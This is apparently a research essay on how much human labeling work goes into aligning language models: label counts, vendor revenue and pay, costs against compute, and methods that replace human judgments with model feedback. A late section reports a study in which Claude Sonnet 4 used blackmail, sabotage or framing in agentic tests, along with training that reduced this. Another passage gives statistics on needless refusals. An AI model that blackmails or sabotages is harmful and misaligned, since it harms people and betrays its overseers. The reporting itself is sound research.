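In the model card for Llama 3, released in April 2024, Meta reported "over 10M human-annotated examples" in the fine-tuning data but did not define an example. If each example is a comparison, Llama 3 used about seven times as many comparisons as Llama 2. If an example is one prompt with one answer, as in the Llama 2 paper, each comparison contains two examples, so 10 million examples would make about 5 million comparisons, 3.5 times as many as for Llama 2. The number of comparisons would be lower if the total also includes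 demonstrations. The total could also include labels collected for Llama 2.

Three months later Meta released Llama 3.1. The new card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), lists over 25 million synthetic (model-generated) examples in the same place and gives no count of human ones. It still mentions human data from vendors, so the missing count doesn't mean that Meta had replaced its labelers. The accompanying paper describes six rounds of post-training, with new preference labels in each. It breaks the labels down by subject (82 percent general English, 7 percent coding, 6 percent reasoning and tool use, 5 percent other languages) but doesn't give the total.

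The use of human-written answers, by contrast, did shrink. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, told the podcast Latent Space that Llama 3's post-training used basically no answers written by people. The Llama 3 paper does mention small amounts of human-curated data, as well as the edited answers. Linguists and native speakers supplied 2.4 percent of the multilingual training examples, mostly contributing prompts. According to Interconnects, Scialom has also said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF rather than on written instructions.

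People still supplied many of the prompts and judgments. For each prompt from a labeler, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers with the model, then used a reward model trained on people's past comparisons to select the best one for training. The selected answer replaced one that a person would have written by hand two years earlier.

Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, which were cheaper than human ones and did not depend on labelers' expertise. For about a million of them, it ran the code and kept only dialogues that passed every check. It also relied mostly on synthetic data for very long documents, because reading them was too tedious and slow for labelers. In mathematics, however, Meta asked people to write problems for skills it found the model lacked.

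Meta wrote that most of its training data was model-generated, but it could still have used more human labels than ever. Determining whether human work is shrinking requires a count of the human labels, because their share can fall while their number stays the same. If Meta had kept 10 million human examples and added 25 million synthetic ones, people would have produced 29 percent of the total. Another 25 million synthetic examples would reduce that to 17 percent.

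The chipmaker NVIDIA did publish a count. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports about 20,000 items of human data, half of them demonstrations and half preference data. Models generated over 98 percent of the alignment data, so the total must have been more than a million items. Llama 2, a weaker model, had used about 70 times as many human items. NVIDIA's preference data covered five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, rather than only which answer was better, so each item probably gave the reward model more information than a single comparison in Meta's data. When NVIDIA published the report, that reward model ranked first on RewardBench, a test of how well such models pick the better answer.

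The 20,000 items cover only the labor that went directly into NVIDIA's own dataset. NVIDIA generated its synthetic prompts with Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI had trained on its own preference data. It also took real prompts from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. A developer that starts from other companies' aligned models inherits some of their supervision labor, so its own count can fall even if the total labor behind its model does not.

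### Where the counts stop

The leading closed developers, which do not let outsiders download their models, published no counts after the first generation. OpenAI wrote that it had collected more comparisons for GPT-4 but did not say how many. Anthropic mentioned adding some non-English human feedback for Claude 2, also without giving a number. Google has described collecting preferences from human raters for Gemini, but Chalkidis found no figure for any version. He also found no explanation in the GPT-5 and Claude 4 documentation of how the developers used human-collected data, or whether they used any in training.

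Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not necessarily better documented. Google gives no counts for its open Gemma models either, and Meta says only that it used human data from vendors and synthetic data for Llama 4. Alibaba described how annotators ranked answers for Qwen 2 and listed the labeling criteria for Qwen 2.5. Chalkidis marks the volume for the Qwen family as unavailable in one place but refers to millions of pairs for Qwen 2.5 in another, so Qwen has no row in the table. His survey runs to September 2025 and omits DeepSeek, Kimi and the Allen Institute's OLMo, and some of those developers may well publish more.

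Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the silence. Developers may want to keep their methods secret, have little new to report about collecting preferences, or prefer to write about reasoning and agents. In any of these cases, the number of human labels could have kept rising without being reported. Alternatively, developers may have replaced many of the labels with model feedback, in which case the number has probably fallen.

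There is some evidence that the amount of human work has grown without developers disclosing it. Chalkidis cites journalists' reports from 2023 and 2024 that companies outsource this kind of work on an industrial scale, mostly to poorer countries. Developers' documents don't acknowledge that scale, an omission he calls "labor obfuscation". But models have since become much better at judging each other's answers. Anthropic still had crowd workers choosing preferred answers in September 2026, though it is unclear whether it buys ten thousand labels a year or ten million.

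Meta is the only developer in the table with counts of human-produced data for two generations of its models, but it did not define the unit of the second count.

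## What expert labor costs and how fast spending has grown

Developers have stopped publishing how many labels they use, but their spending on human data is easier to track. Much of it goes to a few vendors that recruit the workers, and journalists and analysts have reported those vendors' revenue. Estimating the amount of supervision labor from a vendor's revenue also requires the average pay per hour and the share of the work that concerns a model's behavior. Rough figures exist for pay, but nobody publishes the share.

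### From crowd work to professional work

A labeler without legal training can tell whether an answer about the law is clear and polite, but not whether it is correct. As models got better at everyday tasks, developers needed more people who could judge the harder ones. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) described bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors taking on this work through Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a hiring tool, now supplies such professionals to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

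General labeling still exists but pays much less. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide from a recruiting-software company, gives a range from $15 an hour for entry-level work to more than $500 for some experts. According to the website AI Productivity, Mercor cut the pay on one data-labeling project for Meta from $21 to $16 an hour in late 2025. The same site lists pay of up to $250 an hour for a dermatologist and $150 for a poet.

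In October 2026 recruiters offered up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg reporting. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

The October figures are the maximum pay for particular openings, and few people may earn them. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) cautions that the listings don't establish how common such assignments are or how steadily contractors get paid hours. Listed rates can also be misleading. A legal job board lists Mercor's *Civil Rights Attorney* at $1,750 to $2,150 an hour, but the description gives the same amounts per task. The task is to build a lawyer's digital workspace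 with intake notes, pleadings and email threads. If pay is per task, an attorney who finishes in five hours earns about $400 an hour, while one who takes twenty earns about $100 an hour.

Pay also depends heavily on the platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks many vendors' job boards. On December 4, 2026, for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, Surge's median advertised rate was $300 an hour, while another vendor, Volga Partners, offered $24.

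Averages are more useful for estimating hours. Mercor's average was $85 an hour in October 2025, according to its investor Felicis. Fortune (2026) reported $86 in January, Mercor itself reported more than $95 in July, and EconoTimes reported $110 in October. But in November Mercor's website listed an "average contracted rate" of $90. The last two figures may measure different things, since an average over contracts counts someone who works one hour a week as much as someone who works forty.

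Mercor's average therefore rose by between 6 and 29 percent in about a year. The difference in pay between general and professional work is much bigger. A developer that moves a job from a $16-an-hour labeler to a $90-an-hour expert pays more than five times as much per hour.

### Booked revenue and run rates

Vendors and their investors often quote an annualized run rate, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is much higher than booked revenue, which is what the company took in over a whole period.

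Mercor is an example of how much annual revenue and run rate can differ. It had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. Its 2025 revenue was therefore about $361 million, but the research firm Sacra estimates that its run rate at the end of that year was $760 million, more than twice as much. By June 2026 the run rate had reached $2 billion, which means about $167 million in that month, or more than a quarter of the half-year's revenue.

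| Vendor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, booked | about $335 million | about $870 million | $2 billion (forecast in April 2025) | no figure |
| Scale AI, run rate at year-end | $760 million | $1.5 billion | no figure | no figure |
| Surge AI, annual revenue | no figure | $1 billion to $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion | no figure |
| Mercor, booked | no figure | no figure | about $361 million | $614 million (first half) |
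| Mercor, run rate at year-end | $1 million | $34.6 million | $760 million | $3 billion (end of October) |

The investment firm BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimated Scale's 2023 revenue from a Scale spokesman's remark that revenue grew 160 percent in 2024. The 2024 figure is more reliable because The Information took it from documents shown to investors, who had been told to expect more than $1 billion. The year-end run rates come from Asplund's *Scale at $760M ARR* and Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025), which also gave the forecast for 2025.

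Scale's growth rate for 2024 depends on the measure used. Its booked revenue grew 2.6-fold, while its year-end run rate about doubled. Weinberg reports in *Scale AI's Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half* that sales in the first half of the year nearly quadrupled to almost $400 million. All three figures are correct, so a growth rate for "human data spending" means little without the dates and type of revenue it covers.

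Vinn and Hu (2025) reported that Surge had revenue of over $1 billion in 2024, and a Forbes item reposted by Gondola put it at $1.2 billion. The 2025 figure, from Moreau's (2026) *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, is less well sourced. If it is right, Surge's revenue grew by 17 to 40 percent in a year when Mercor's run rate rose 22-fold.

Some of the growth at one vendor is business that another has lost. Vinn and Hu reported that Surge was seeking investors in 2025 while customers were leaving Scale. Adding up revenue across vendors avoids counting this shift as growth, but estimates for the same vendor don't always agree. The Information reported that the AI training business of Handshake, a job site for graduates, had grown to a run rate of nearly $1 billion from between $5 million and $10 million a year earlier. Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality* estimates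 $1.1 billion for Handshake in April 2026, up from $245 million a year before. Handshake grew about a hundredfold by the first account and more than fourfold by the second. Sacra's higher starting figure may include Handshake's older recruiting business.

### Mercor's revenue in hours

Mercor has published enough to estimate how many hours its contractors work. About two thirds of its revenue goes to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. For the first half of 2026, that share comes to about $409 million. At $95 an hour, this would pay for 4.3 million hours, equivalent to 4,100 people working full-time for six months. The total would be 3.7 million hours at $110 and 4.8 million at $85. The average pay per hour worked could be well below $85 if the people who work the longest hours earn the lowest rates. At $50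 an hour, the total would be 8.2 million hours.

About 91 percent of the revenue came from companies that make AI models. If contractors received the same share of that revenue, those companies bought about 3.9 million hours of labor from this one vendor in six months, at $95 an hour. That is about 33 times the roughly 118,000 hours that Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would have taken at five minutes each.

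Daily payouts allow a comparison over time. The hours in the last column are the payout divided by the average pay.

| Date | Paid to contractors per day | Average pay per hour | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Felicis) | $1.5 million | $85 | 17,600 |
| January 2026 (Fortune) | $2 million | $86 | 23,300 |
| July 2026 (Mercor) | $4 million | $95 | 42,100 |
| November 2026 (Mercor) | $4 million | $90 | 44,400 |

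The payouts are round numbers from Mercor and its investor, but they fit the leaked accounts, because $409 million over six months is about $2.3 million a day, which is between the January and July figures. At EconoTimes' average of $110 an hour, the November payout would cover 36,400 hours a day. Mercor's hours thus grew between 2.1-fold and 2.5-fold in 13 months, while its payouts grew 2.7-fold. Most of the extra money went to more hours rather than higher hourly pay. These figures don't cover the earlier switch from crowd workers to professionals, because Mercor's business was built on professionals.

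Headcounts would have given a very different impression. Fortune reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. The January hours average about five and a half a week for each of them, but Fortune found that some contractors worked 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, so many of those hired must have had no work at the time. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) reports that Mercor's network has more than five million experts. The November hours would average less than four minutes a week across that many people.

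Revenue will become a worse guide to hours worked if Mercor meets its margin forecast. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Mercor forecasts 56 percent for 2030. At that margin, contractors could receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, so Mercor could double its revenue while paying contractors only about a third more. Foody, who runs the company, writes that it spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries.

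Mercor's customers are changing as well. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reported that the company devoted much of its November 2026 funding announcement to its plans for selling to ordinary businesses. Mercor expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Helping a bank test its own agents may be valuable, but it isn't part of the work needed to align the next leading model.

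### Human data against computing power

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that human data cost 3.1 times as much in 2024 as compute, the computing power used to train models. Their data figure is the total estimated revenue of major labeling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. Their compute figure is the total compute cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They also estimate that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They conclude that human data is probably the main marginal cost of training a leading model and will hold back AI progress if these trends continue.

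The two figures behind the 3.1 ratio differ in scope. Zhu and Kang say they counted only the final training runs, so their compute figure omits the experiments a developer runs beforehand. The vendors' revenue includes sales of data for experiments, data that developers threw away, and data for models outside the comparison. Some of that revenue has nothing to do with language models, since Scale's main business used to be labeling data for self-driving cars.

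Company accounts give a better sense of how spending on human data compares with spending on compute. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 expenses of three developers for which it could find data. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, and $2.9 billion on everything else, including all salaries. Even if all of that $2.9 billion had gone to human data, Anthropic would have spent less on it than on research compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai report staff costs separately, which allows a tighter upper limit on their human data spending. Human data could have cost MiniMax at most 61 percent as much as research compute, and Z.ai at most 26 percent, assuming that purchased data falls under "other" expenses. Epoch AI considers its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of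 the company's projections, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the result.

Zhu and Kang's ratio makes more sense for estimating what one more model will cost a developer that already has its researchers, computers and experimental results. The developer then pays for the final training run and any new data the model needs. MiniMax trained its M1 model with about $500,000 of compute on 140,000 examples. If people had made each example for $100, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 examples, which Zhu and Kang value at $60,000, or 167 times the compute. They point out that data would still cost more than compute if their price per example were ten times too high.

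But the $100 is an assumption about what a person would charge, and developers can copy many examples from another model or collect them from existing sources. The hypothetical $14 million would have been only about a tenth of the $142 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. A developer can also reuse the examples for its next model, while it has to pay for each new training run.

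The 88-fold growth figure is much harder to defend. Scale alone earned about $335 million in 2023. If the market had grown 88-fold from that amount, it would have reached more than $29 billion in 2024, when Scale, Surge and Mercor together earned about $2 billion. Surge's 2023 revenue isn't public, but even if it had been zero, the three companies' combined revenue would have grown only about sixfold.

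Zhu and Kang write that Mercor largely drives their growth figure and that they don't expect such rates to continue. Mercor would have had little effect on a market total, though. Its run rate rose from $1 million to $34.6 million, and adding those amounts to Scale's revenue changes the growth only from 2.6-fold to 2.7-fold. The 88-fold figure is probably some average of the vendors' separate growth rates, in which a tiny startup counts as much as the market leader. Zhu and Kang are still probably right that spending on human data grew faster than the cost of final training runs, since Scale's 2.6-fold growth is twice their figure for compute. They are also right to recommend that organizations tracking AI progress track data costs, since those records would have resolved much of the uncertainty about growth.

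### How much the spending matters

In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will Depue estimates that developers pay outside vendors about $7 billion a year for data, not counting what they spend internally. He expects this to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030.

Depue's argument starts with pretraining, where models improve when developers increase the amount of data along with the size of the model. Until now, the internet has supplied that data almost for free. He estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text and thinks developers will soon exhaust it. They are also running out of hard problems with checkable answers for reinforcement learning. Much of the knowledge models still lack, such as how a particular office handles an unusual case, has never been made public, so he argues that developers will have to buy it from companies or pay experts to produce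 it.

Depue also thinks each new dataset becomes more valuable as models improve. Data that takes an agent from doing 99 percent of a job to doing all of it removes the need for a person beside it, so that data can justify a price that would have been absurd earlier. He sees early signs of this in the market, which has moved toward rare expertise and realistic environments while revenues kept rising.

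In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh bases a related argument on how slowly models learn. He says each skill a model acquires takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples, draw up rubrics and explain their reasoning, whereas a trained programmer can pick up a new language without a hundred teachers. He cites job listings for people who convert old documents into polished Word files. He also notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He infers that data must be driving most of the progress, because it is easy to copy by querying a competitor's model, while training tricks are not easy to copy.

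Those who disagree think developers could do without most of this spending. They argue that AI progress would be less than 25 percent slower if each company held its spending on people who label or write individual examples at about $100 million a year. Researchers and experiments cost far more than labels, and much of the improvement in data comes from research into better ways of selecting and generating it, which requires few people to look at individual examples. AI models are also good at producing data and building environments, so that part of the work gets cheaper as models improve. They also think most labeling requires sound general judgment more than expertise deeper than the model's, and that a model trained on labels in some fields can improve in fields where developers bought none.

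Freezing a developer's data spending at $100 million a year would cut it by about 90 percent, since Lu, citing a 2025 investigation by Time, puts each major developer's spending at roughly $1 billion a year. If that cut slowed progress by less than a quarter, most of the labor would contribute rather little per hour, but it could still be worth buying. For a company with Anthropic's 2025 expenses of $9.7 billion, the extra $900 million would be about 9 percent of the budget, a reasonable price for avoiding even a 15 percent slowdown. So data spending could grow rapidly even if it had only a small effect on progress and the models didn't need all that work.

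The two sides disagree most concretely about cybersecurity. Depue believes Anthropic's models lead in that field because the company collected specialized data for it. The skeptics see no sign that Anthropic hired large numbers of security experts to label data, and take its progress as evidence that skills carry over between fields. Both could be right about Anthropic's purchases only if the specialized data came mostly from software and models, which would mean that Anthropic needed the data but not much expert labor to produce it. A breakdown of the company's spending by field would show who is right.

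Even in Depue's forecast, spending on human data grows more slowly than AI capability, as measured by METR's time horizon. Spending would rise from $7 billion to $100 billion in four years, or 94 percent a year, while the time horizon more than triples each year at its long-run pace of one doubling every seven months. The elasticity of spending with respect to the time horizon would therefore be 0.56 in dollars, and lower in hours if pay keeps rising. The past two years look similar. The three large vendors earned about $2 billion in 2024, and Depue's total for roughly mid-2026 is $7 billion. These figures give an elasticity of 0.53, which is probably too high because the 2024 sum leaves out smaller vendors.

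### The share that goes to alignment

An elasticity measured for all human data applies to alignment supervision only if alignment work is a constant share of the total. No vendor or developer publishes that share. Descriptions of the work suggest that most of it teaches models skills. In Fortune's examples, contractors use detailed rubrics to grade financial memos and legal briefs. The attorney who builds a mock workspace gives agents a place to practice legal work. Some of the work also affects how models behave, as when a lawyer marks down a brief for citing an invented case.

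Vendors do advertise one kind of work that is clearly alignment labor, red-teaming and AI safety. AITraining.jobs lists a median rate of $90 an hour for such roles open to US residents, the same as for mathematics and science. Medians on individual platforms range from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery, so estimates of hours worked depend on which rate is used. If safety work received a tenth of what Mercor's contractors earned from model developers in the first half of 2026, that would be about $37 million, which pays for 745,000 hours at Mercor's median or 414,000 at the overall median.

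The advertisements don't list the hours for each role, so the share can't be calculated from them. Vendor revenue also excludes what developers spend on their own safety staff.

A change in alignment's share of spending would matter more than the level of that share. If alignment took 20 percent of the $2 billion in 2024 and 10 percent of the $7 billion in 2026, spending on it would have risen from $400 million to $700 million, an elasticity of 0.24 against the time horizon. If the share had gone from 10 to 20 percent, spending would have risen from $200 million to $1.4 billion, an elasticity of 0.82. To reach an elasticity of 1, the share would have to triple in two years. That is possible if the share started small, but the change would not show up in a vendor's total revenue.

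## Replacing human judgments with model judgments

Developers can reduce the human hours a model needs by replacing some of the human labels used in training with another model's judgments, called model feedback. Model feedback costs very little per label, and for some kinds of label it has replaced people almost completely. Its effect on total human work depends on which jobs people still have to do and how much more supervision developers buy once it becomes cheap.

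### Constitutional AI, step by step

The best-known early method comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless model without having people label which answers were harmful. They started with a model that people had trained to be helpful, but had not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

1. The researchers write principles in plain language, 16 for criticizing answers and 16 for comparing them. One of the second set asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
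2. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behavior. Asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
3. The same model criticizes its answer using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. In the wifi example, the critique mentions privacy and the law, and the new answer advises against the idea. The model goes through this four times for each prompt.
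4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a principle, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label, so a close call counts as 55 to 45, say, instead of as a clear win.
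6. The researchers add human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture and run reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's, but kept human labels for helpfulness. The feedback model made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, and people made 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, 43 percent of the total. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model imitated these to produce another 140,335. The method spared crowd workers only the task of picking the more harmful of two replies, which was probably quicker than writing the prompts.

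Crowd workers also did the final testing, making more than 18,000 comparisons between model versions. They rated the new model as more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The test favored the new model, however, because Anthropic had told its testers to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones. The human labels were collected under earlier instructions, which had led labelers to reward evasiveness.

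A standard is much easier to change when it is written down. Some of the new models became preachy and told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage this and had the model produce new labels. With human labels, they would have had to hire people again.

### Later methods

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google researchers Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and model labels on equal terms, which Bai and colleagues had not done. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for RLHF with labels made by a model. The researchers had a large model explain which of two answers was better and then choose. They asked it twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, because models tend to favor one position. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to those of the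 model before this training 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for training on human labels, a difference that could be due to chance. In harmless dialogue, training on model labels did better, producing 88 percent harmless answers, compared with 76 percent for human labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried skipping the reward model and having the labeling model score every answer from 1 to 10 during training. This worked at least as well as using a reward model, and it avoids relying on comparisons that go out of date, since the labeling model always scores the current answers of the model being trained.

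OpenAI's rule-based rewards divide each judgment into smaller ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, turned a written safety policy into statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the usual score:

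total reward = reward model's score + w1 × P(statement 1) + w2 × P(statement 2) + …

The weights come from examples that a model wrote to be good or bad in known ways. The researchers labeled 518 answers themselves to tune the grader's instructions. The human alternative took about 27,000 ratings by experienced annotators, roughly 50 times as many. The difference in effort was smaller, because labeling each of the 518 answers meant checking a long list of statements.

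The model trained on human ratings gave no unsafe answers in OpenAI's human evaluation, but it refused 15 percent of acceptable requests. For the model trained with rule-based rewards, both error rates were about 3 percent. OpenAI's combined score, which weights the two errors equally, was 97.1 for the rule-trained model and 91.7 for the human-trained one. A developer that considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human-trained model.

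Much of the trouble with the human ratings came from the data the researchers had asked for. Their first model refused every acceptable request in the test because the annotators' comparisons contained too few examples of bad refusals. Some annotators also favored answers with a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. The rules fixed such problems but replaced only a small part of the human data. Safety ratings made up about 1 percent of the reward model's training data, and the rest were human comparisons for helpfulness.

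The method also depends on a capable grader. OpenAI's smallest model judged the statements correctly 44 percent of the time and its largest 94 percent, so more capable models made this saving possible.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches reasoning models the safety policy itself. A model first receives the policy with each prompt and reasons about which rules apply. A grader that also has the policy selects the best results, so nobody has to write example answers. OpenAI then trains the model on these results with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules, and uses the grader again for reinforcement learning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in such models to the base model, which suggests that the training doesn't fully override what the model learned in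 pretraining.

Rubric graders need a rubric for every task. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that edit PowerPoint files, two models drafted the rubrics, but six experts spent about 150 hours revising them. The researchers found more faults when they tried the rubrics on sample solutions.

Even Handshake, which sells expert labor, has tried to produce rubrics without experts. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had a model draft several rubrics for a task, keep the one that best separated the sample answers, add missing criteria and delete poor ones. Scores from the resulting rubrics agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9 percent better than those from the next-best automatic method did. That figure compares two automatic methods, so it doesn't measure how much a developer would lose by replacing its experts.

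Automatic rubrics tend to miss specialized detail. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured the general intent of a human rubric but not its fine-grained clinical criteria. Models did better when shown rubrics that people had written for similar questions. In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found that other rubric generators named most of the experts' criteria but left out the values. Such a rubric might require an answer to state a company's debt without giving the correct figure, so a grader could accept any number.

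Anthropic's current method starts from the constitution it published in January 2026. The earlier version listed separate principles, while the new one explains the reasons behind them. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to produce conversations, answers, rankings of answers and texts about the constitution, all of which can be used to train later models. The document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), credits "several Claude models" as contributors alongside the human authors.

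*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time in tests where an agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 model-written examples of an AI resisting such temptations, but this reduced the rate only to 15 percent. Selecting the examples with Anthropic's reward model worked even less well, probably because that model judged these situations poorly.

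They then tried training on examples in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude drafted and improved the scenarios, wrote an answer to each, and rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. The misbehavior rate fell to about 1 percent, and the method needed only a 28th as much text as the best version of the direct approach. Without the final rewrite, the rate would have been 19 percent. A developer would once have paid people by the hour for this skilled editing. But researchers still had to work out why Claude misbehaved and try many versions of the data, and they have tested these methods systematically only on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models.

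| Method | Judgments that models took over | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | which answer is less harmful | principles, sample critiques, many attack prompts, helpfulness comparisons, final testing |
| RLAIF | which answer is better | the labeling model's instructions, human labels to check them against, final testing |
| Rule-based rewards | whether an answer follows the safety policy | the policy, the statements and rules, 518 labeled answers, helpfulness comparisons, labeled test prompts |
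| Deliberative alignment | whether reasoning and answer follow the policy | the policy, checks of the finished model |
| Rubric graders | whether an answer meets each criterion; often the first draft of the rubric | specialist criteria and correct values, revision of drafts, reference rubrics for testing |
| Training on the 2026 constitution | writing, rewriting and ranking examples | the constitution, diagnosis of failures, design of the datasets, some preference labels |

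Much of the remaining work is writing and design, which research staff do once per policy or problem. The hours this takes grow with the number of new domains and kinds of failure.

### Cost per label

The most detailed recent cost comparison comes from outside chatbot training. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model labels for training small classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowd workers labeled 5,000 comments for $416. GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28, after another model had picked out the ones about immigration for $6.14. A human label cost 8.3 cents and a model label, including that filtering, cost 0.13 cents, a ratio of 63 to 1.

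The saving on the whole project would have been much smaller. Six people did the human labeling in 26 paid hours. They labeled 3,800 comments once each for training and gave the other 1,200 three or six votes each to create a reliable test set. If the pay in each phase is divided according to the number of votes, the test set cost about $250 of the $416 total. The researchers still needed that set to check the model's labels. Had they used people only for the test set and GPT-5.2 for everything else, they would have spent about $285, a saving of just under a third, and 88 percent of that $285 would have gone to people.

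Other estimates of the price gap vary widely. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports the price of labeling nine answers to one prompt, and Lambert gives typical figures for 2026.

| Source | Judgment | Person | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | one comparison | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| *HRLAIF* | all pairs among nine answers | about ¥150 | ¥0.35 | about 430 |
| Hakimi and colleagues | one comment | $0.083 | $0.0013 | 63 |
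| Lambert | one preference label | $1 or more | under $0.01 | over 100 |

The cost gap depends on how many people judge each item, what they earn and which model replaces them. *HRLAIF* assumed three annotators per pair and a cheap model, GPT-3.5. Hakimi and colleagues paid about $12 an hour. Paying Mercor's average of $90 an hour for the same 26 hours would have raised the ratio of human to model cost from 63 to about 360. Moving from crowd workers to experts therefore strengthens the incentive to use models, if models can judge expert work.

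### Label quality

Hakimi and colleagues trained four types of classifier on labels from crowd workers and on labels from GPT-5.2. With 3,800 labels from either source, the classifiers did about equally well, except that one type did clearly better with GPT-5.2's labels. With nearly 25,000 model labels, three of the four scored higher than their human-trained versions, in one case by 0.771 to 0.726 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth still did better with human labels. The human labels were a fairly weak baseline, because each training comment had only one crowd worker's vote and the workers often disagreed.

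The model also made different kinds of mistakes. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 reported hostility 49 percentage points more often than people did. Classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident when they were wrong, assigning more than 90 percent confidence to 11 to 30 percent of their errors, compared with 2 to 14 percent for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderation team that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore miss more errors.

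Lambert describes synthetic preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". Random human mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of labels, but a model that mistakes most talk of border control for hostility will repeat the error over another 20,000 labels. Model labels can also be poor for a whole type of task. *HRLAIF* found that they were much less accurate on problem-solving than on open-ended questions, and that a modified labeling procedure recovered only part of the accuracy.

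Good labels from GPT-5.2 also depended on earlier human work. When the researchers asked it a single broad question, it marked 30 percent of the comments as hostile. When they asked first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively, it marked 22 percent, the same share as in the human test set. They had come up with the two questions because people disagreed too much in a pilot with a single question.

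### Why cheaper model feedback can raise the human share of cost

Suppose a developer produces supervision from H hours of human judgment at wage w and M units of model judgment at price p. Economists often describe such a combination with a constant elasticity of substitution, s:

supervision = [a × H^((s−1)/s) + b × M^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here a and b reflect how useful each input is. The number s measures how readily one can replace the other, and is unrelated to the supervision elasticity defined earlier. A developer that minimizes its costs buys both inputs until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of supervision. That gives

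H / M = (a/b)^s × (p/w)^s

and multiplying both sides by w/p gives the ratio of spending:

human spending / model spending = (a/b)^s × (w/p)^(1−s)

If s is above 1, a fall in p lowers the human share of spending, because the developer replaces people with models faster than models get cheaper. If s is below 1, the human share rises, because the two inputs work more like a car and its driver. When cars get cheap, the driver's wage becomes most of the cost of a taxi ride.

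The table shows what happens when p falls a hundredfold, assuming the developer initially spends equal amounts on people and models and buys the same amount of supervision afterward. At s = 1, where the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, the shares of spending don't change.

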